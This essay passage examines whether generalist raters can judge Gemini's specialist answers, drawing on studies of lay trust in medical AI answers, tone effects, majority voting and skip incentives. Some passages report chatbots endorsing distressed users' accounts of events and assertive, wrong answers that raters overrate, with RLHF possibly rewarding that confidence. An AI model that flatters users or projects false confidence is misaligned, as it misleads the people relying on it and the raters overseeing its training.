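Most of Gemini's prompts are probably easier than GPQA's questions. A reliable website can often answer a patient's question about a heart drug, whereas GPQA's questions were chosen to be hard to answer by searching. But GPQA's non-experts also had far more time than the rater who got five minutes per task, and they chose between answers that came without explanations. A chatbot's wrong answer usually comes with an explanation that makes it look right. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) is closer to this situation because it includes flawed solutions to GPQA questions. Experts were asked to write these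 with errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.

### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested lay readers on real questions from a health website. Four physicians graded the answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In the experiment most like the Gemini raters' work, 96 people each read ten questions, with one answer per question, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written it. They rated as valid 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

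Suppose these readers had seen an accurate and an inaccurate AI answer side by side, chosen the one they considered valid, and picked at random when they judged both the same way. They would have chosen the accurate answer 54% of the time. This estimate may be too low, because a direct comparison gives raters a clue that these readers lacked. If two answers list different antibiotics, for example, at least one of them may be wrong. The physicians' "low accuracy" group also included answers they had found doubtful but not plainly wrong.

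The readers' confidence in their own understanding is more troubling for the GlobalLogic rule. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 4.58 for accurate AI answers, 4.48 for inaccurate ones and 3.97 for doctors' answers. Going by these figures, someone told to rate the parts they understand would feel entitled to rate nearly all of an inaccurate AI answer.

Lay people did much better in a more recent survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. Participants agreed that a reply was accurate 75% of the time when it was and 23% of the time when it wasn't. By the same coin-toss arithmetic, *p* would be about 0.76. These were common complaints, though, and Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate themselves; no clinician checked them.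 Results also varied a lot by topic, with 11% of participants accepting the inaccurate advice about heartburn and 36% accepting the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

When one answer is much better than the other, expertise may hardly matter. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice about medication from physicians and from ChatGPT. A beginner preferred the physicians' advice in 69 of 70 cases, and an expert preferred it in all 70. They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors. The beginner reported errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers and the expert in 56%. The beginner probably knew more about drugs than a generalist rater at GlobalLogic, and two versions of Gemini are likely to be closer in quality than ChatGPT and a physician were.

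### How a confident tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check chatbots' news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbots to sound cautious or assertive, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

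| Tone requested | Marked wrong by crowd workers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but the crowd workers reported the fewest errors in them. Hosking and colleagues had told the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay rates imply that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers. Few of these tasks needed specialist knowledge. The workers probably missed errors because they didn't check, so a super rater with a doctorate could easily miss them too when rushed.

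The experiment also bears on whether raters can judge only some parts of an answer. The researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a completely different prompt, which made the answer irrelevant but no less factual. The workers marked these answers down for factual accuracy as well as relevance. If a general impression can spread like this from one score to another, a rater who likes the layout of a medical answer may also rate its accuracy too highly, even if the form scores the two separately.

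Workers also gave assertive answers higher marks for overall quality (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues found hints that this preference affects training. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from the company Cohere when workers rated the two equally good. The models differed in other ways too, so this evidence is preliminary.

Denecke and Gabarron found that tone made little difference to lay readers of medical advice. But their participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it was supposed to sound tentative, so the survey was a weak test of tone.

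### What averaging can and cannot fix

Google's defense that ratings are useful in aggregate is partly right, and an invented example shows how far it goes. Suppose Google compares two models on specialist prompts, and model A truly gives the better answer on 60% of them. If raters pick the better answer with probability *p*, the share of comparisons that A wins is

0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)

The first term counts the prompts where A is better and the rater notices. The second counts those where B is better but the rater picks A.

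| Chance of picking the better answer (*p*) | Model A's win rate | Ratings needed to detect the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 57% | About 200 |
| 0.55 | 51% | About 10,000 |
| 0.45 | 49% | None would help, because B appears to be better |

The last column uses the common rule of thumb that a lead should be at least twice its standard error. With *n* ratings, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√*n*, so detecting a lead of *d* takes roughly 1/*d*² ratings. When the lead shrinks from seven points to one, Google needs 49 times as many ratings.

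Collecting ten thousand ratings is feasible, since one team of Gemini raters got through 12,000 queries in four days. If raters are only slightly better than chance and their errors are random, Google can make up for their low accuracy by paying for more ratings.

Averaging of this kind worked well for legal documents. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys compared AI-written legal work deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Single comparisons matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, but rankings that combined the 50 or so comparisons on each task had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 is perfect. The attorneys did worse when they scored documents one at a time against a detailed checklist, so breaking an answer into separate scores doesn't necessarily make a rating more accurate. The attorneys were judging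 work in their own profession, unlike the Gemini raters who worried about the new rule.

Majority voting doesn't correct errors that raters share. If 101 people vote independently on which of two answers is better, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more confident, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

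In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined chatbot replies to people in distress for endorsements of the user's account of events, such as who was to blame for a quarrel. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Lay raters also found replies written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those written in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed users' accounts more often. The study shows that lay raters can miss the same problems, and that a majority vote doesn't correct for this. However, its raters were looking for one particular behavior, whereas a Gemini rater usually judges the whole answer.

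A shared preference can reverse a ranking even when raters are right more often than not. In the earlier example, suppose model B writes more confidently than model A, so raters recognize B's better answers 80% of the time but A's only half the time. They are then right on 62% of prompts, but A wins only 38% of the comparisons and looks clearly worse.

### Paying people to skip when they are unsure

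GlobalLogic's old rule relied on raters to decide when to skip. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, worked out how to pay crowd workers so that it is in their interest to skip questions they are unsure about. The employer hides a few questions with known answers among the rest and bases a bonus on those.

Suppose there are three hidden questions and the bonus starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer doubles it, each skip leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents, and one who skips all three keeps the 10 cents. If a worker is 60% sure of an answer, giving it multiplies the expected bonus by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so answering pays more on average than skipping. At 40% sure, the multiplier is 0.8, so skipping pays more. An employer who wants workers to answer only when they are at least 75% sure can multiply the bonus by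 4/3 for each correct answer instead of doubling it.

Shah and Zhou tried the scheme on nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who received a fixed amount per correct answer. Skipping left fewer answers to combine, but majority votes on the multiple-choice tasks were still more accurate in most cases, often with half as many errors or fewer. The total cost was about the same or lower.

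These questions, such as whether a photo shows the Golden Gate Bridge, had definite answers, but many Gemini prompts don't. Google could still build hidden questions from pairs of medical answers that physicians had already compared. Shah and Zhou also proved that no payment scheme can make workers skip honestly if someone who skips everything gets only the minimum payment. It is not known whether GlobalLogic counted skipped tasks against a rater's productivity. If it did, its raters had a reason to guess even under the old rule.

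Even with the right incentives, people have to notice when a question is beyond their expertise. In *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), people with graduate-level training in machine learning compared 210 pairs of research plans. One plan in each pair contained a planted flaw, and the reviewers could mark a comparison as unclear. They later accepted 166 of the pairs as fair tests. In those, they had chosen the flawed plan 46 times and marked only six as unclear. The researchers warn against treating this as a measure of human performance, partly because they had favored pairs that AI models got wrong. Still, unlike Gemini raters, these reviewers knew that one plan in every pair was flawed, and they rarely said they couldn't tell which.

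Expertise in a related field may not be enough to judge an answer reliably. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts deferred to the AI model's answer significantly more often when a question was only close to their specialty than when it was squarely within it. A super rater with a biology doctorate who receives a cardiology prompt would be in a similar position.

### Four ways to handle a prompt the rater doesn't understand

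The example of models A and B can also illustrate Google's choice with rough numbers. Suppose half the raters who receive specialist prompts know the field and pick the better answer 85% of the time, while the other half don't and pick it 55% of the time. Suppose also that each prompt goes to one rater, and to another only if the first skips it.

| Policy | Prompts needed to detect A's lead | Style feedback from raters outside the field |
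|---|---|---|
| Skip, and discard the prompt | About 410 | None |
| Skip, and reassign the prompt to an expert | About 200 | None |
| Rate with a note, and use the note | About 400 | Yes |
| Rate with a note, and ignore the note | About 625 | Yes |

On the medical content, ignoring the notes is worse than discarding all ratings from raters outside the field. Those raters are nearly guessing, which lowers the average lead from seven points to four, and the extra ratings don't make up for that. Even if Google uses the notes to give these ratings much less weight, they add very little, since it needs only slightly fewer prompts than if it discards them.

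The case for the new rule rests mostly on other benefits, the first of which is coverage. The table covers a case in which half the raters know the field, but if no available rater knows cardiology, a policy of skipping and discarding yields no human ratings of cardiology answers. Under the new rule, someone would at least notice if Gemini refused a reasonable question or answered a different one. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers agreed closely about refusals, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.64 for factual errors.

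Lay raters also know things about style that a specialist may have forgotten. Most people who ask Gemini about their heart aren't cardiologists, and a cardiologist is a poor judge of whether they will understand the reply. Shekar and colleagues found that lay readers understood the AI answers better than the doctors' answers. This is useful evidence about how clearly the answers were written, but not about whether they were medically correct.

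The rule's third advantage is that it records raters' uncertainty, and there is some evidence that such records are useful. Reviewers in *Tampered ML* could say how confident they were in each choice. After seeing the planted flaw, they accepted the pair as a fair test in 90% of the cases where they had been highly confident, but in only 46% of the 13 cases where their confidence had been low. *FindTheFlaws* reports that new experts disputed the official answers to seven GPQA questions, and that an original reviewer had already expressed doubt about several of them. But these people all had relevant training. A generalist's note may be less informative, and a rater who wrongly believes they understand an answer won't write one.

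Reassigning prompts to experts gives the best information about content, but it costs more, and experts sometimes disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject-matter experts labeled texts that several AI models had also labeled. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models were divided. Google could use disagreement among models to identify difficult prompts that need several experts instead of one, without relying on raters to recognize what they don't know.
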